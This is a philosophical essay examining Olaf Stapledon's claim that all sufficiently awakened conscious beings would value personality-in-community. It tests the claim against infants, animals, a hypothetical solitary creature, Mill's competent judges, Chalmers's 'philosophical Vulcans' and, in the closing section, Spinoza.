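# Whether All Conscious Beings Would Value Personal Growth and Community

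## What it would mean for these values to be universal

The universality claim is that all conscious beings, or all beings of some stated kind, value personal growth and community, or would if they were developed enough. It belongs to both ethics and the philosophy of mind because it combines a view about what is worth wanting with a view about what minds are like. One of the plainest statements of it comes from a lecture on space travel.

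Olaf Stapledon (1886–1950) was a British philosopher and novelist, best known for *Last and First Men* (1930) and *Star Maker* (1937), fictional histories of intelligent life spanning billions of years. He drove ambulances under fire in the First World War and earned a doctorate in philosophy in 1925. According to the University of Liverpool, he taught philosophy for many years in its extramural department and for the Workers' Educational Association.

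On 9 October 1948 Stapledon spoke in London to the British Interplanetary Society, a group of spaceflight enthusiasts. The science fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke had invited him, according to *Star Maker*, Long and Osborne's (2011) report on a later symposium about his work. In the lecture, printed as *Interplanetary Man?* (1948), Stapledon asked what humanity should do with the other planets once it could reach them. It might exploit them for luxury, use them to gain power for its own sake, or use them to bring out the most developed human capacities. He thought luxury and power were poor aims, and that people had to say what they ought to do with themselves before they could say what to do with the planets. His answer was an ideal he called personality-in-community, in which distinct persons develop through mutual insight, respect and shared creative work.

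Near the end of his lecture, Stapledon claimed that the ideal "will surely be recognized" in any age or galaxy by beings whose awareness matches that of humans at their best, because the nature of an awakened consciousness implies it. He called it "nonsense" to suppose that such beings might permanently seek quite different values. One listener, R. A. Smith, found it hard to feel any kinship with the engineered planetary humans the lecture described. Stapledon replied that he could accept any life-form, however alien, if it held to the fundamental values, and that these must apply to all races at all times.

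In *Stapledon's Interplanetary Man*, an otherwise sympathetic study of the lecture, the planetary scientist Ian Crawford (2012) called the claim "little more than an assertion" and thought it at least as likely that independently evolved minds would be too different for constructive dealings of any kind. He may be right, but his paraphrase, that awakened beings will "share the same set of values", is one reading among several. Within a single paragraph, Stapledon describes such beings as recognising the ideal, finding it acceptable, and having a related ideal as their ultimate goal. These descriptions are not equivalent, since a person can recognise an ideal without acting on it.

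### Conscious in which sense

The word "conscious" has no single correct meaning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consciousness* (2004) lists six senses in which a creature may be conscious, from being able to sense and respond to its surroundings to being aware that it is aware. Three notions matter for the universality claim. Phenomenal consciousness is having experiences at all. Nagel's *What is it like to be a bat?* (1974) gave the usual criterion for it, that "there is something it is like to be that organism". Self-awareness is knowing oneself as a subject of experience. Other-awareness is knowing others as subjects of experience distinct from oneself.

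*A survey of views about infant consciousness* (Passos-Ferreira and Chalmers, 2026) reports 247 responses from people who attended two conferences on consciousness in 2025. Three quarters thought newborns are conscious in Nagel's sense. Most thought newborns have sensations and emotions, but only 24 per cent thought they have conscious experience of a cognitive kind. The largest group, 49 per cent, thought self-consciousness begins at around six months or later, while about one in eight thought it begins at birth or earlier. These are the opinions of interested people, not measurements, and much depends on how little can count as a self. *Self-Unity as Ground Zero of Learning and Development* (2019) cites research in which newborns distinguished sensations that arise within the body from those that arise outside it. This ability amounts to a minimal bodily self, which is far less than understanding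 that one's mother has experiences of her own.

Dogs are harder to place. The survey had no question on them, but 92 per cent of respondents held that some cats are conscious, and dogs are presumably no less likely to be. Lenkei, Faragó and colleagues (2021), in *Dogs (Canis familiaris) recognize their own body as a physical obstacle*, had 32 dogs stand on a small mat and asked them to give an object to their owner. When the object was attached to the mat, the dogs could lift it only by stepping off, and they did so sooner and more often than when it was attached to the ground. Dogs therefore seem to understand that their bodies can get in the way.

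Researchers have given mirror tests to dogs, rats, hooded crows and Asian elephants, and only the elephants have shown signs of recognising themselves, according to *Comparing the Performances of Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) and Gorillas (Gorilla gorilla gorilla)* (2025). A mirror may be the wrong test for an animal that relies on smell. *Sociality and self-awareness in animals* (2023) describes an experiment in which dogs spent longer investigating their own odour when it was mixed with another. All this evidence concerns how a dog relates to its own body and scent, not whether it understands that another dog, or its owner, has experiences.

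Whether all conscious beings value community depends on what "conscious" means. If it means having experiences, newborns are almost certainly a counterexample, since nobody can value others as persons without some grasp that other persons exist. If it means being self-aware, newborns are probably excluded and dogs are a debatable case. If it also requires knowing that others have experiences, the claim covers only beings that share all three capacities with ordinary adult humans, and it might be true.

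Nagel thought that conscious experience occurs on other planets in countless forms that humans cannot imagine, and he doubted that having experience implies anything even about how an organism behaves. On the broad reading, all of these creatures value growth and community, so defending it requires an argument that goes well beyond the definition of experience.

### Growth and community, and what resembles them

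Personal growth here means the development of a being's capacities for awareness, feeling and action. Not all change is growth in this sense, since a man may change by losing his languages in old age. Growth often brings power, but a being can also gain power without growing. An emperor, for example, may double his territory without noticing or understanding anything that he missed before. Stapledon saw no difference in principle between a species determined to leave a big mark on the solar system and a boy who throws stones at windows. He was equally critical of comfort. In his imagined world of push-button luxury, people are "spoilt children" who never grow up, and their intelligence withers because they have no need to use it.

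"Development" is ambiguous, however. If growth simply meant becoming better, anyone who valued the good would value growth, and the claim would be empty. Growth must therefore be identified by features we can recognise before deciding what is good: finer discrimination between things, a fuller and more accurate picture of the world and of other minds, feelings that fit their objects, and action that depends less on habit. By this measure, a poisoner who masters toxicology has grown in one respect. A defender of the ideal can accept this and add that the poisoner probably understands little of what his victims feel.

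Community is a relation in which individuals value one another as persons. Stapledon used the example of a couple, John and Jane. John is aware of Jane as a conscious being whose character and needs differ from his own. He accepts her as she is, takes responsibility for her, and is changed by knowing her. They both cherish the "we" they form. Stapledon thought that love or friendship may lead a person to want something similar in all dealings with others, however slight.

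He set this apart from herding, which he put down to an impulse to be with others combined with an impulse to dominate them, and from arrangements in which each party uses the rest for private advancement. A rough test is to ask what happens when someone replaces the other party. Give a sheep a new flock overnight and, as far as safety in numbers goes, it has lost nothing. Give a merchant a new supplier, just as cheap and reliable, and as far as trade goes the merchant has lost nothing either, even after forty years of courteous business. Replace Jane with an equally agreeable woman and John has lost Jane. (Real sheep and real merchants may have attachments too. The test separates the relations, and one pair of individuals can stand in several of them at once.)

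Growth and community can also exist separately. A being that lived entirely alone might still sharpen its perception and learn a great deal. Stapledon tied the two together by holding that there is no true personality outside true community. Without that premise, the universality claim is two claims, and one could be true while the other is false.

### Valuing something for its own sake

The universality claim is that all conscious beings would value personal growth and community for their own sake (final value), not just as means to other things (instrumental value). Nearly any intelligent creature, whatever it wanted, would find better reasoning and reliable allies useful, so it would be unsurprising if such creatures valued learning and cooperation instrumentally.

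Stapledon granted that love and fellowship have survival value, but denied that this fundamentally explained them, because it left out the human power of being interested in other things "for their own sake". His earlier position seems slightly different. According to The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Stapledon, Olaf*, *A Modern Theory of Ethics* (1929) treats the fulfilment of individual capacities as an intrinsic good and community as a necessary prerequisite for it. Taken strictly, this gives final value to growth and leaves open whether community is more than a condition for it. In the 1948 lecture, community is part of the ideal itself. A creature that sought company only to improve its mind would fit the 1929 position but fall short of the lecture's ideal.

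### Nine versions of the claim, and what would refute them

A hypothetical creature, the recluse, lives in the ocean beneath the ice of a distant moon. It hatched alone and has never met another conscious being. It feels warmth, hunger and pleasure, and it can solve unfamiliar problems. It is content, and has no desire for company or personal growth.

Versions of the universality claim differ in which beings they cover and in what is claimed about them. The table shows what would refute each combination. Since the claim is that beings value both growth and community, indifference to either one is enough to refute it.

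| Who | They do value both | They would if they developed | They ought to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every conscious being | Any being with experiences that is indifferent. The recluse would do, and so does a newborn. | A conscious being that develops fully and stays indifferent. | A conscious being with no reason to value them: a newborn, if nobody ought to do what they cannot. |
| Every self-aware person | The recluse, if it knows itself as a subject; or one human being who cares for neither. | The recluse, if it came to know itself, the world and other minds well, and stayed indifferent. | A sound argument that a self-aware recluse makes no mistake and misses nothing it has reason to want. |
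| Every sufficiently developed person | The recluse, but only if it already has that knowledge. | The same case, since these persons have developed already. | A sound argument that even a fully aware recluse has no reason to want company or growth. |

The versions differ greatly in strength. A newborn is a counterexample to the strongest, that every conscious being already values these things, because it is conscious but does not yet value them. It does not refute the others. A single fully developed person who was indifferent to these things would refute all six versions in the "do" and "would" columns, because that person would also be self-aware and conscious. The versions about what beings ought to value would still need to be answered with an argument about reasons, since observing the recluse living happily in its ocean could not show that it has no reason to live otherwise.

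The recluse is hypothetical, so it cannot refute a generalisation about the beings that actually exist. But Stapledon claimed that the ideal follows from the nature of awakened consciousness, and a merely possible counterexample is enough to refute a claim of that kind. Describing the recluse doesn't show that it is possible, since a person can also describe a largest prime number, which cannot exist. A defender may argue that the recluse is impossible too, because a mind that had never met another could not become self-aware.

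The phrase "if they developed" is also hard to apply to some animals. A newborn can gain a full awareness of other minds by growing up, but a dog cannot, so asking what a dog would value with that awareness means asking about a different sort of animal. Stapledon's novel *Sirius* (1944) is about such an animal. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction describes Sirius as a dog with enhanced intelligence, consciousness and sensibility, and it is doubtful that facts about him are also facts about ordinary dogs.

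Stapledon's own claim belongs in the bottom row of the table, which covers sufficiently developed beings, and he qualified it in two ways. He said that such beings could not *permanently* seek quite different values, so a passing phase of indifference would not refute the claim. He also made an exception for perversion, by which he meant a mind's departure from its line of growth through obsession with a minor need, such as power. This exception is reasonable if there is evidence of perversion besides the lack of these values. For example, a miser who can now see people only as debtors has lost an awareness he once had, and others can observe the loss. But if the only sign of perversion in the recluse is that it does not want company, then nothing could ever refute the claim, and we would learn nothing about minds from it.

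### Valued by everyone, and good

Something is not necessarily good just because all beings value it. If a catastrophe killed every creature except those that enjoyed cruelty, all remaining beings would value cruelty, but the deaths of the others would not make it good. Something can also be good without everyone valuing it. If everybody settled into Stapledon's world of luxury and lost the taste for friendship, friendship might still be worth having. Stapledon himself had to assume that people can fail to value what is good, since he called such a life "spiritual degradation" even though the people living it had no complaints.

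An extra premise can connect universal agreement to goodness. If "good" means whatever fully aware beings would value, then their agreement guarantees goodness, and the dispute is over whether to accept that definition. Agreement could instead be treated as evidence, since minds with unrelated histories might all arrive at one ideal because each had discovered something true about value. But they might also share the ideal because similar survival pressures had shaped them all, which would make their agreement much weaker evidence.

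Stapledon asked his audience, "Is 'good' simply whatever man wills?" He declined to answer yes or no, and compared the question to asking whether an electron is a particle or a wave. But a little later he said the test of the highest good was "the verdict of the most lucid consciousness itself". By that test, an awakened recluse that stayed indifferent to community would count against its goodness as well as its universality.

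## Olaf Stapledon's argument from awakened consciousness

Stapledon spread his argument for the universality claim across three works. The 1948 lecture gives the conclusion and most of the reasons, but several steps are clearer in a conference address published in 1944 and in a journal article, *Personality and Liberty* (1949), which he described as a "brief and dogmatic sketch". Across the three, he reasons from how a mind comes to want anything to what every developed mind will want.

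### What a mind meets

Stapledon began with a subject, by which he meant only whatever has experiences and responds to them. He left open whether a subject is an immortal soul, and whether a mind has a centre that joins its experiences or is a net of experiences with no centre. A subject considered apart from any world has no character or purposes. It acquires both from the things it meets, which he assumed are real whether or not anybody experiences them.

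In the lecture, Stapledon arranged these things in widening rings. The innermost is the mind's own body in its physical surroundings, and he thought a young infant experiences nothing else. The next rings hold conscious persons, then societies, then abstract ideas. He counted humanity as a whole among the societies, though he thought it was only beginning to be one. A mind may also have a sketchy awareness of the universe that contains all of these.

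The ring of persons includes the child itself as well as its mother. A person discovers his own character much as he discovers other people's, and he can be wrong about it. For example, a man may think he is generous until his brother asks him for a loan and he finds he is reluctant to give it. Stapledon's argument depends on including the self in this ring, because a mind's own needs and other people's needs are then facts of the same kind.

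Stapledon's account of ideas explains what he meant when he said that the nature of awakened consciousness implies the ideal. A true idea is a feature that minds have noticed in particular things. The idea of a dog, for example, is whatever all dogs distinctively have in common. A false idea combines real features wrongly, as the idea of a centaur joins half a man to most of a horse. The ideal way of life is also an abstraction, and he said it emerges from the nature of personal beings much as the law of gravity emerges from the behaviour of falling objects. He thought that anyone who looked closely enough at what persons are like would find the ideal there, without deriving it from a definition of the word "conscious". If the comparison with gravity is apt, a counterexample would have to be a recluse that could really exist, since a merely conceivable one counts against his claim no more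 than a story about floating stones counts against physics.

One weakness of the comparison with gravity is that people often ignore the ideal, whereas a dropped stone always falls. A feather falls slowly because of the air, and anyone can check this by dropping one in a vacuum. Stapledon proposes perversion as the cause of human failures. It would have to explain them just as well as the air explains the feather's slow fall, and others would have to be able to check for it without first looking to see whether the person has failed.

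### Espousal, growth and perversion

Stapledon held that all values arise when a conscious mind espouses a need that already exists, meaning that it takes up the need as something to be met. For example, when a person's body needs food, the person takes up that need and wants to eat. A child may need glasses for a year before anyone notices, and nobody values meeting that need until the child, a parent or a teacher takes it up. Value therefore depends on both the world and a mind, which is presumably why Stapledon would not say outright whether "good" is simply whatever people will.

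According to Stapledon, people do not espouse all their needs. They knowingly reject some needs to meet others, as a climber goes without sleep to reach a summit. Other needs stay unconscious, or become conscious only in a distorted form. People also espouse needs that nobody has, as when a reader longs for the hero of a novel to win or a citizen treats the nation as a person with wants of its own. Stapledon thought people make such mistakes because the mind actively works on what it receives, and can do so badly.

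Stapledon defined growth as involving awareness, feeling and action together. A growing mind's awareness of the world becomes more accurate, wider and more connected. Its feelings and actions become more appropriate, and its actions also become more creative. He thought this process was uncomfortable. At every stage the mind is prejudiced in favour of the needs it already knows, and the established self "fights for its life" against a wider view and stagnates if it wins.

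Stapledon described the larger changes as a kind of death and rebirth. The earliest probably comes when an infant realises that it is a continuing self and that its mother is another self. Adolescence may bring a second, and religious conversion a third. But he distinguished a conversion that shows someone new values from a spurious one that returns them to wishes they should have outgrown. He considered conversion to a religion mainly concerned with one's own salvation in the life to come spurious.

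Stapledon remarked in passing that perversion, the departure from this line of growth, affects everyone in one way or another. This makes perversion a matter of degree, and much more common than the "special cases" he set aside in the lecture.

### Spirit as a way of living

Stapledon called the ideal way of life "the spirit", by which he meant a way of experiencing and behaving. To prevent misunderstanding, he compared the phrase in the 1944 address to "the spirit of the game", which nobody takes to refer to a ghost. He also often compared the spirit to the Tao, or "Way", of the Chinese sages. A person who lives by it tries to be fully and truly aware of the world, to feel about each thing as it deserves, and to act creatively in response. Stapledon said the person does this without prejudice in favour of himself, his family, his nation or even the human species.

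His most ordinary example comes from the 1944 address. He caught a colt eating his hedge and charged at it, shouting. The colt moved a yard or two and stared at him. As he stared back, he began to think of their shared ancestors, back through reptiles and fishes to the primeval ocean. He felt compassion for the colt as a conscious being, and amusement that they were both so annoyed about a hedge. He granted that psychology could explain this reasonably well, up to a point. He called the experience spiritual because he had become aware of more of what was in front of him, and because this wider view changed how he felt.

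For Stapledon, the way of the spirit is also communal, most obviously in love and public service. He held that the higher kinds of art and thought are equally "operations in and for a 'we'". This "we" is made up of separate individuals who have freely taken on one another's needs, and is not a group mind. He opposed a society that treats its members as cells of one body as strongly as he opposed one of pure self-interest. In the lecture he said that the more diverse these individuals are the better, if they have the imagination to enter into one another's points of view.

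### The argument in five premises

The numbering below is not Stapledon's, but each premise has a basis in what he wrote.

1. Values arise when a mind espouses needs that it finds in the world.
2. Minds develop by becoming aware of the world more accurately and more widely.
3. The needs of other persons are among the facts about the world.
4. Awareness of a need, if it is free from prejudice, leads to espousing it.
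5. There is no true personality without community.

Therefore, every sufficiently developed being will recognise personality-in-community as its ideal.

As a mind develops, it becomes aware of more of what exists, including other people's needs. If it is aware of those needs without prejudice, it espouses them, and they become part of what it values. But a mind can care about others without wanting community with them. A rich man may send money to strangers for thirty years and never want to hear from any of them. Premise 5 is meant to link caring about others to wanting community. Every person needs to develop as a person. If persons can develop only in community, anyone who wants them to develop must also want community.

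Whether this makes community valuable for its own sake depends on how persons need it. If they need it as a plant needs soil, community is only a means. But if being in community is part of being a person, as playing with someone else is part of playing a duet, nobody could want to be a person without wanting to be in community. Stapledon wrote that personality "involves" community, which suggests the second view but does not prove it.

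The argument depends mostly on premise 4. Stapledon wrote that espousal is the "appropriate" attitude to any need considered by itself, which is a claim about how minds should respond. To show that developed beings *would* value community, he needs the stronger claim that minds do respond this way when nothing interferes. His reason for thinking so comes from the rings of objects. The bare subject meets even its own hunger as an object and has to take it up. If it takes up its own needs when it meets them, and another person's needs are just as real, then only the familiarity of its own needs explains why it should stop there. One can reply that a mind feels the pain of its own hunger but has to infer somebody else's, and that this difference would remain even without any prejudice.

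The argument could also be circular. Stapledon built appropriate feeling and action into growth, and said that espousing a need is the appropriate response to it. A being that saw others' needs clearly and did nothing about them would then not count as developed, so the conclusion would be true by definition. In the lecture, Stapledon avoids this by referring to beings "developed up to or beyond the *level of awareness*" that humans reach at their best (italics added), which leaves open what such beings would care about. The argument has to use this narrower meaning throughout to tell us anything about alien minds.

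Even if all five premises are true, they show only that a developed being would count other people's needs among its values, not that it would put them first. It might care about others and still think mathematics mattered more. To rank needs, Stapledon proposed that, other things being equal, the needs of two people matter more than the needs of one, and that needs that emerge at higher levels of growth are better in quality than those that emerge at lower levels. He admitted that this was very controversial and needed a discussion he had no room for. The part about higher levels is especially awkward because the argument is supposed to show, among other things, which level is higher.

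A being that never meets anybody is another difficulty for the argument. The recluse under the ice could have an accurate picture of its entire world and find no other person in it, so it would have only its own needs to espouse. To answer this, Stapledon has to rely on the premise that personality requires community, and say that such a creature could never have become a person.

### John, Jane and everybody else

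Suppose Stapledon's John and Jane have one spare room, which contains John's model railway. Jane has started to paint, so she works at the kitchen table and clears it before supper. She needs a room even though John hasn't noticed. When he does notice, his picture of the household becomes more accurate. But if he decides that she needs lessons instead, and pays for a course, he has espoused a need that she does not have.

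Even once John has understood, he still wants to keep the railway. Stapledon thought that lovers remain self-regarding and that hate complicates all love, so he did not expect love to end such conflicts. He thought John's attachment to the railway has an advantage because it is old and familiar. Without that advantage, John would see two needs and no reason to count only one. This doesn't mean he must give up the room, but he can no longer act as if she had asked for nothing. Whatever they arrange, he will accept some self-discipline for her sake and for their shared life.

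Living with a painter also changes John. After a year he sees colours in the garden that he used to lump together as green, and he has learnt that people can need to be left alone without being angry. He might have picked up the colours from a book, but he could hardly have learnt the lesson about people except from someone whose moods mattered to him. Stapledon thought isolated people could not develop in this way. He also held that such development comes as a by-product, as it does for John, who doesn't love Jane in order to improve himself.

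Stapledon extended the argument from two people to everyone through what he called a "passionate generalization". Love requires close personal contact, so nobody can love a whole society. But someone who has experienced love knows what community is, can distinguish it from herding and mutual convenience, and may conclude that it is good wherever it occurs. John then sees that the woman who delivers the post has a point of view too, and he can treat her as a person without loving her.

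The two halves of this example are hard to reconcile. John's love for Jane is a model of community because he values *her* and would not accept a substitute. But the way of the spirit requires appropriate feeling without prejudice in favour of one's own family. By the rule that two people's needs outweigh one person's, John ought to give the spare room to a pair of lodgers who need it more than Jane does. Stapledon could answer that people need particular loves, so an impartial mind would want people to have them. But that would make personal love an exception that impartial concern permits, whereas he had presented it as the source from which wider concern grows.

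### How much he claimed

Stapledon was emphatic in the lecture. He called permanent disagreement "nonsense", and said that the supreme end "cannot but be acceptable" to awakened minds and that the ultimate goal of all awakened beings "must inevitably" be to express the cosmos in their experience and creative action. He was more careful in the article a year later, where he wrote that the way of the spirit appears good in itself to a mind that is "sufficiently conscious of itself and others" and free of irrelevant obsessions. He also wrote that the fully awake discovery of the spirit is "by no means inevitable" and probably rather rare. He thought most people cherish their loved ones and enjoy their life together without any sense that it has universal significance.

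These statements are consistent, because Stapledon claimed that all awakened beings share an ideal, not that beings generally awaken. But the second text shows how few beings the first may cover. If most people who love each other are still not fully awake, the fully awake beings who share the ideal are a small minority, and it would be hard to say which individuals belong to it.

Some in the lecture audience wondered whether humans could communicate with beings whose senses were entirely different. Stapledon replied that no such race was possible, because any race in the same physical universe would have to perceive and handle matter, and so would share at least some of our senses. He evidently thought that all minds meet the same world, at least in the innermost ring, but this does not by itself show that they all meet persons there.

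Stapledon made no claim about the purpose of the universe, and thought it might very well have none. If it had one, he thought, it might be unintelligible to humans and indifferent to everything they value. He compared intelligent worlds to cabbages, which people grow to eat, not to let them flower. He hoped for a commonwealth of worlds but did not predict one, because intelligent races might remain isolated from each other forever, and increasing entropy might end them all before they had achieved much. *The Earth is My Footstool*, a study of Stapledon and H. G. Wells, aptly calls him an "agnostic mystic".

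Stapledon can be sure about what every mind would value while remaining unsure whether the universe has a purpose, because the two questions are separate. Someone can know that everyone in a lifeboat wants to reach the shore without believing that anything intends them to get there. A believer, though, can say that different minds will converge on one ideal because God made them for it. Stapledon gave up that explanation, so he has to explain the convergence entirely by what minds are like and the facts they encounter.

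### Why he relied on neither survival nor religion

By 1948 there was an obvious naturalistic case for community, since creatures who care for each other tend to survive. Stapledon allowed that social conditioning and primitive impulses could provide "quite a plausible explanation" of love and fellowship, but he thought it "sheer dogma" that such an explanation must be complete.

Stapledon's universal claim also required a basis other than survival value, because what helps a species survive depends on where it lives. If community were good only because it aids survival, it would not be good on a planet where solitary ambush hunters did better. The origin of an ability also does not settle whether its results are correct. Counting presumably helped our ancestors, and that is no reason to doubt arithmetic, though in arithmetic we can check the answers. If natural selection would have made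 fellowship feel supremely important to creatures like us whether or not it was, then the feeling is weaker evidence than Stapledon supposed, and calling the evolutionary explanation dogmatic does not change that.

He declined the support of religion for a different reason. Stapledon thought the Christian doctrine that love created the universe went far beyond what human beings could know. In the 1944 address he compared people who rest their values on such doctrines to people who think the earth must stand on an elephant, and the elephant on a tortoise. When they begin to doubt the tortoise, they fear that the earth will fall. He believed something like this had happened in his lifetime, when people who lost their faith concluded that their values had been illusions. He considered materialism an equally frail invention of the intellect.

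Stapledon accepted religious and political people as witnesses. He said that Christians mean the way of the spirit when they speak of a way for a "Church", as Communists do when they speak of a way for comrades. In 1944 he cited the early Russian revolutionaries to show that a passion for fellowship could move great numbers of people who did not believe in God. *Evolutionary Futurism in Stapledon's 'Star Maker'* even describes personality-in-community as his "spiritualized Marxism".

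Stapledon relied most on the testimony of the saints, but he accepted only part of it. He accepted that they had forgotten themselves in concern for others and for the universe, but rejected their explanation that they had been in the presence of God. He conceded that this would not have satisfied the ancient teachers. A saint might fairly object that God was what she experienced, not her explanation of the experience. If Stapledon could decide which parts of the saints' testimony were experience and which were theory, then he created some of their agreement with him.

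### The verdict of the most lucid

Having set aside survival and religion, Stapledon rested the ideal on experience alone. He said the awake mind finds directly that the way of the spirit is the highest good, rather than inferring it. He thought we should believe such a mind because everybody already trusts being alert more than being drowsy. According to Stapledon, that trust is justified because our plans are more likely to succeed when we understand our surroundings better. Spiritual experience, he held, brings an unmistakable sense of being very much awake and shows us things that self-absorption hides.

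This is persuasive about facts, but less so about what is worth pursuing. An alert driver sees the lorry that a sleepy one misses. A burglar also works better when he is alert, but his success is no evidence that burglary is worthwhile. Stapledon would answer that the burglar is not awake enough, since he has not taken in what it will be like for the family to come home. That may be true, but the answer assumes that he would care if he did take it in, which is premise 4 again. The verdict of lucid minds can add to the argument only as testimony, so it matters who the witnesses are.

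John Stuart Mill had appealed to witnesses in a similar way in *Utilitarianism*, first published in 1861. He argued that some kinds of pleasure are better than others, not just greater in amount, and that the way to compare two kinds is to ask people who know both. If all or almost all of them prefer one, leaving aside any feeling that they ought to, it is the more desirable. If they would not give it up for any quantity of the other, it is superior in quality. This last claim is still interpreted in different ways, and *J. S. Mill on Higher Pleasures and Modes of Existence* (Beaumont 2021) examines the reading on which the smallest amount of a superior pleasure is worth more than any finite amount of an inferior one. Mill thought that people who know both kinds prefer the pleasures of the intellect, the imagination and the moral feelings, though a contented fool, who has experienced only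 the other kind, may disagree.

The idea predates Mill. Gibbs (1986), in *Higher and Lower Pleasures*, traces it to the ninth book of Plato's *Republic*, where only the wise can compare the kinds of pleasure because only they have experienced them all. Aristotle said repeatedly that what is truly pleasant is what seems so to the wise and good. Stapledon's judges resemble Aristotle's more than Mill's, since they need a good condition of mind as well as wide experience.

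Gibbs asks whether the agreement of Mill's judges makes one thing better than another or only indicates that it is better, and the same question applies to Stapledon. Gibbs argues that agreement can only indicate it. If judges had to learn the agreed verdict before they could tell which pleasure was better, none could ever begin, just as nobody could vote if the only way to decide were to find out who had won. Stapledon called the verdict of the most lucid consciousness "the criterion", which sounds as if the verdict makes the ideal good. But he also said that the awake mind sees parts of reality that others miss, which fits better with treating its verdict as evidence. On that reading, the judges could in principle be mistaken.

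Stapledon's judges are much harder to identify than Mill's. To find out whether someone is competent to compare opera with beer, one can ask whether he has spent evenings with both and pays attention to what he feels, without knowing which he prefers. Mill also let the majority decide when competent judges disagreed, whereas Stapledon made no provision for a minority. If one fully awake being in a hundred preferred a solitary life, Mill's rule would still favour community, but Stapledon's claim that all such beings must accept it would be false.

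Mill and Stapledon are most alike in how they explain people who reject or abandon higher values. Many people begin with noble enthusiasms and sink into indolence and selfishness, but Mill denied that they had compared the higher and lower pleasures and preferred the lower. He believed they had already lost the capacity for the higher pleasures, which he compared to a tender plant that dies if neglected. Stapledon attributed dissent to perversion. Both explanations may be true of some people, but both are also convenient for their authors. Mill's is easier to check because he named causes we could look for, namely work that leaves no time for the higher pleasures and company that doesn't encourage them.

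Even highly qualified judges might not reach the verdict Stapledon expects. Gibbs imagines a man who likes both good talk and good food and has two sets of friends. One set talks brilliantly but serves mediocre dinners, and the other cooks superbly but is dull. He may enjoy the talkers more and still refuse to give up the cooks, because the life he likes best includes both. A lucid being might likewise judge community to be one of the best things in life, to be enjoyed alongside music, the study of stars, or long periods of solitude. That would support Stapledon's claim that such a being values community, but not his claim that community is part of the supreme end.

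### Who decides that a judge is awake?

A judge's own sense of being awake is not enough to show that the judge is awake, since people often dream that they are awake, and someone who is drunk may feel more lucid than ever. Stapledon had to agree, because he thought that some religious conversions are spurious, and the people who undergo them are presumably as certain as anyone else. Having other awakened beings certify the judge doesn't solve the problem, since someone would then have to certify them.

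Judges cannot be required to agree with the ideal either, because that requirement would guarantee their unanimity, which would then be no evidence for the ideal. Stapledon came close to imposing this requirement when he said that the spirit is evident to the awake mind unless obsession has perverted it or a theory "such as materialism or theism" has bemused it. Read strictly, that disqualifies most of the saints whose testimony he relied on, as well as a materialist who has thought about the matter for forty years and isn't persuaded.

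Human agreement is also flawed as evidence because people can give the right answer without having reached it themselves. Stapledon wrote that in a healthy society, people who have never experienced love may accept "at second hand" that community is good, because the society's traditions have conditioned them to. If nine out of ten people in a survey praised fellowship, their answers alone would not show which of them were speaking from experience.

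Stapledon needs a way to recognise a lucid mind without relying on its opinion of community. His own definition of awareness suggests testing whether a being correctly predicts what others will feel and do, notices needs that nobody has mentioned, can state an opponent's view in terms the opponent accepts, and gives up beliefs about itself when the evidence turns against them. None of these tests presupposes that the being wants company. They might still not produce a single ranking of minds. In a 1944 address, Stapledon asked who could judge whether Shakespeare or Plato was the more developed human being, and he did not attempt an answer. His own judgements were also open to dispute. In the same address he held that the will to found a society of true fellowship had inspired Lenin and his followers, but many people would have said that Lenin understood the needs of others poorly.

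The tests would still work well enough at the extremes, and they would make the claim falsifiable. The recluse would need a chance to meet others before anyone could apply most of the tests. If it then came to understand its visitors accurately, passed every test, and swam back down to live alone, it would be a dissenting judge, and Stapledon would have to explain what it had failed to notice.

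## Does having a mind bring a drive to develop it?

Personal growth is half of Stapledon's ideal, and his argument also relies on it, since a mind that never became more aware would never discover what others need. Circumstances might force some minds to grow, but the universality claim would be much stronger if every mind wanted to grow simply because it was a mind. A more basic question is whether being conscious makes a creature want anything at all.

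### Minds without feeling

The philosopher David Chalmers develops an argument in *Sentience and Moral Status*, first made in his book *Reality+* (2022), about imaginary beings he calls philosophical Vulcans. They consciously perceive, think and act, but never feel pleasure, pain, happiness or suffering. The name comes from *Star Trek*, though the Vulcans there do have emotions and have learnt to control them. Chalmers knows of no human being who is a philosophical Vulcan. Jo Cameron, a Scottish woman, feels no physical pain and little or no fear, anxiety or sadness, but she has plenty of positive feelings.

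Chalmers uses Vulcans to ask which beings matter morally. He thinks it would be monstrous to kill a Vulcan to avoid an hour's drive, and that a Vulcan's life matters about as much as a human's. Part of his case is that Vulcans can have goals. A Vulcan might work to advance science because it judges science important, though it would feel no satisfaction when an experiment succeeded. He points out that neuroscientists distinguish wanting from liking, and argue that different brain systems produce them and that each can occur without the other.

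Some philosophers reply that part of desiring something is feeling pleased at getting it or at the prospect of it, so a Vulcan would desire nothing. Chalmers cites a remark from Kant's lectures that rational beings without the capacity for pleasure and displeasure would know all objects without being moved by any of them. Chalmers answers that we do many mundane things that bring us no pleasure. This is true, but a man who fills in his tax return without pleasure may be doing it to stop worrying about the fine. The people who do these tasks all have feelings, so their behaviour is weak evidence about a creature without any.

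Smithies, in *Affective Consciousness and Moral Status*, argues that a being has moral status only if it can feel pleasure or displeasure. He holds that any explanation of why unconscious beings lack moral status also excludes Vulcans, conscious beings that can feel neither. *Sentience, Vulcans, and zombies* (2024) argues that Vulcans give us reason to accept that consciousness in general matters. Neither view would settle what a Vulcan values, since a being such as a newborn can matter without valuing anything in particular.

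The blog post *Vulcan Interests and Moral Status* (2020) separates whether Vulcans matter from whether anything in their lives is good or bad for them. It tentatively holds that nothing in their lives is basically good or bad for them, and suggests that this might itself be bad for them compared with the lives they could have. In that case, we would have strong moral reasons to give them feelings if we could. Acquiring feelings would count as personal growth, but a Vulcan astronomer might refuse the operation because she would lose a month at the telescope. If the post is right, growth could be good for a being with no drive towards it. This fits the claim that conscious beings *ought* to value growth, but does not support the claim that they do.

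Even if Chalmers is right that Vulcans can have goals, being conscious does not determine which goals they have. One Vulcan might want to understand the stars, and another to count the same floor tiles every day. If a conscious being could have no goals and just watch whatever passed in front of it, then consciousness alone would bring no values, and a drive to grow would have to come from some other feature of minds.

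### Spinoza on striving and joy

The Dutch philosopher Baruch Spinoza (1632–1677) argued in the third part of his *Ethics* (1677) that everything, stones as well as people, strives to persevere in its being as far as its own power allows. He reasoned that nothing contains anything that could destroy it, so destruction always comes from outside, and each thing therefore opposes whatever would destroy it. He thought this striving was the thing's actual essence. When a being is conscious of its striving, Spinoza called the striving desire, and he held that we judge things good because we desire them, not the other way round.

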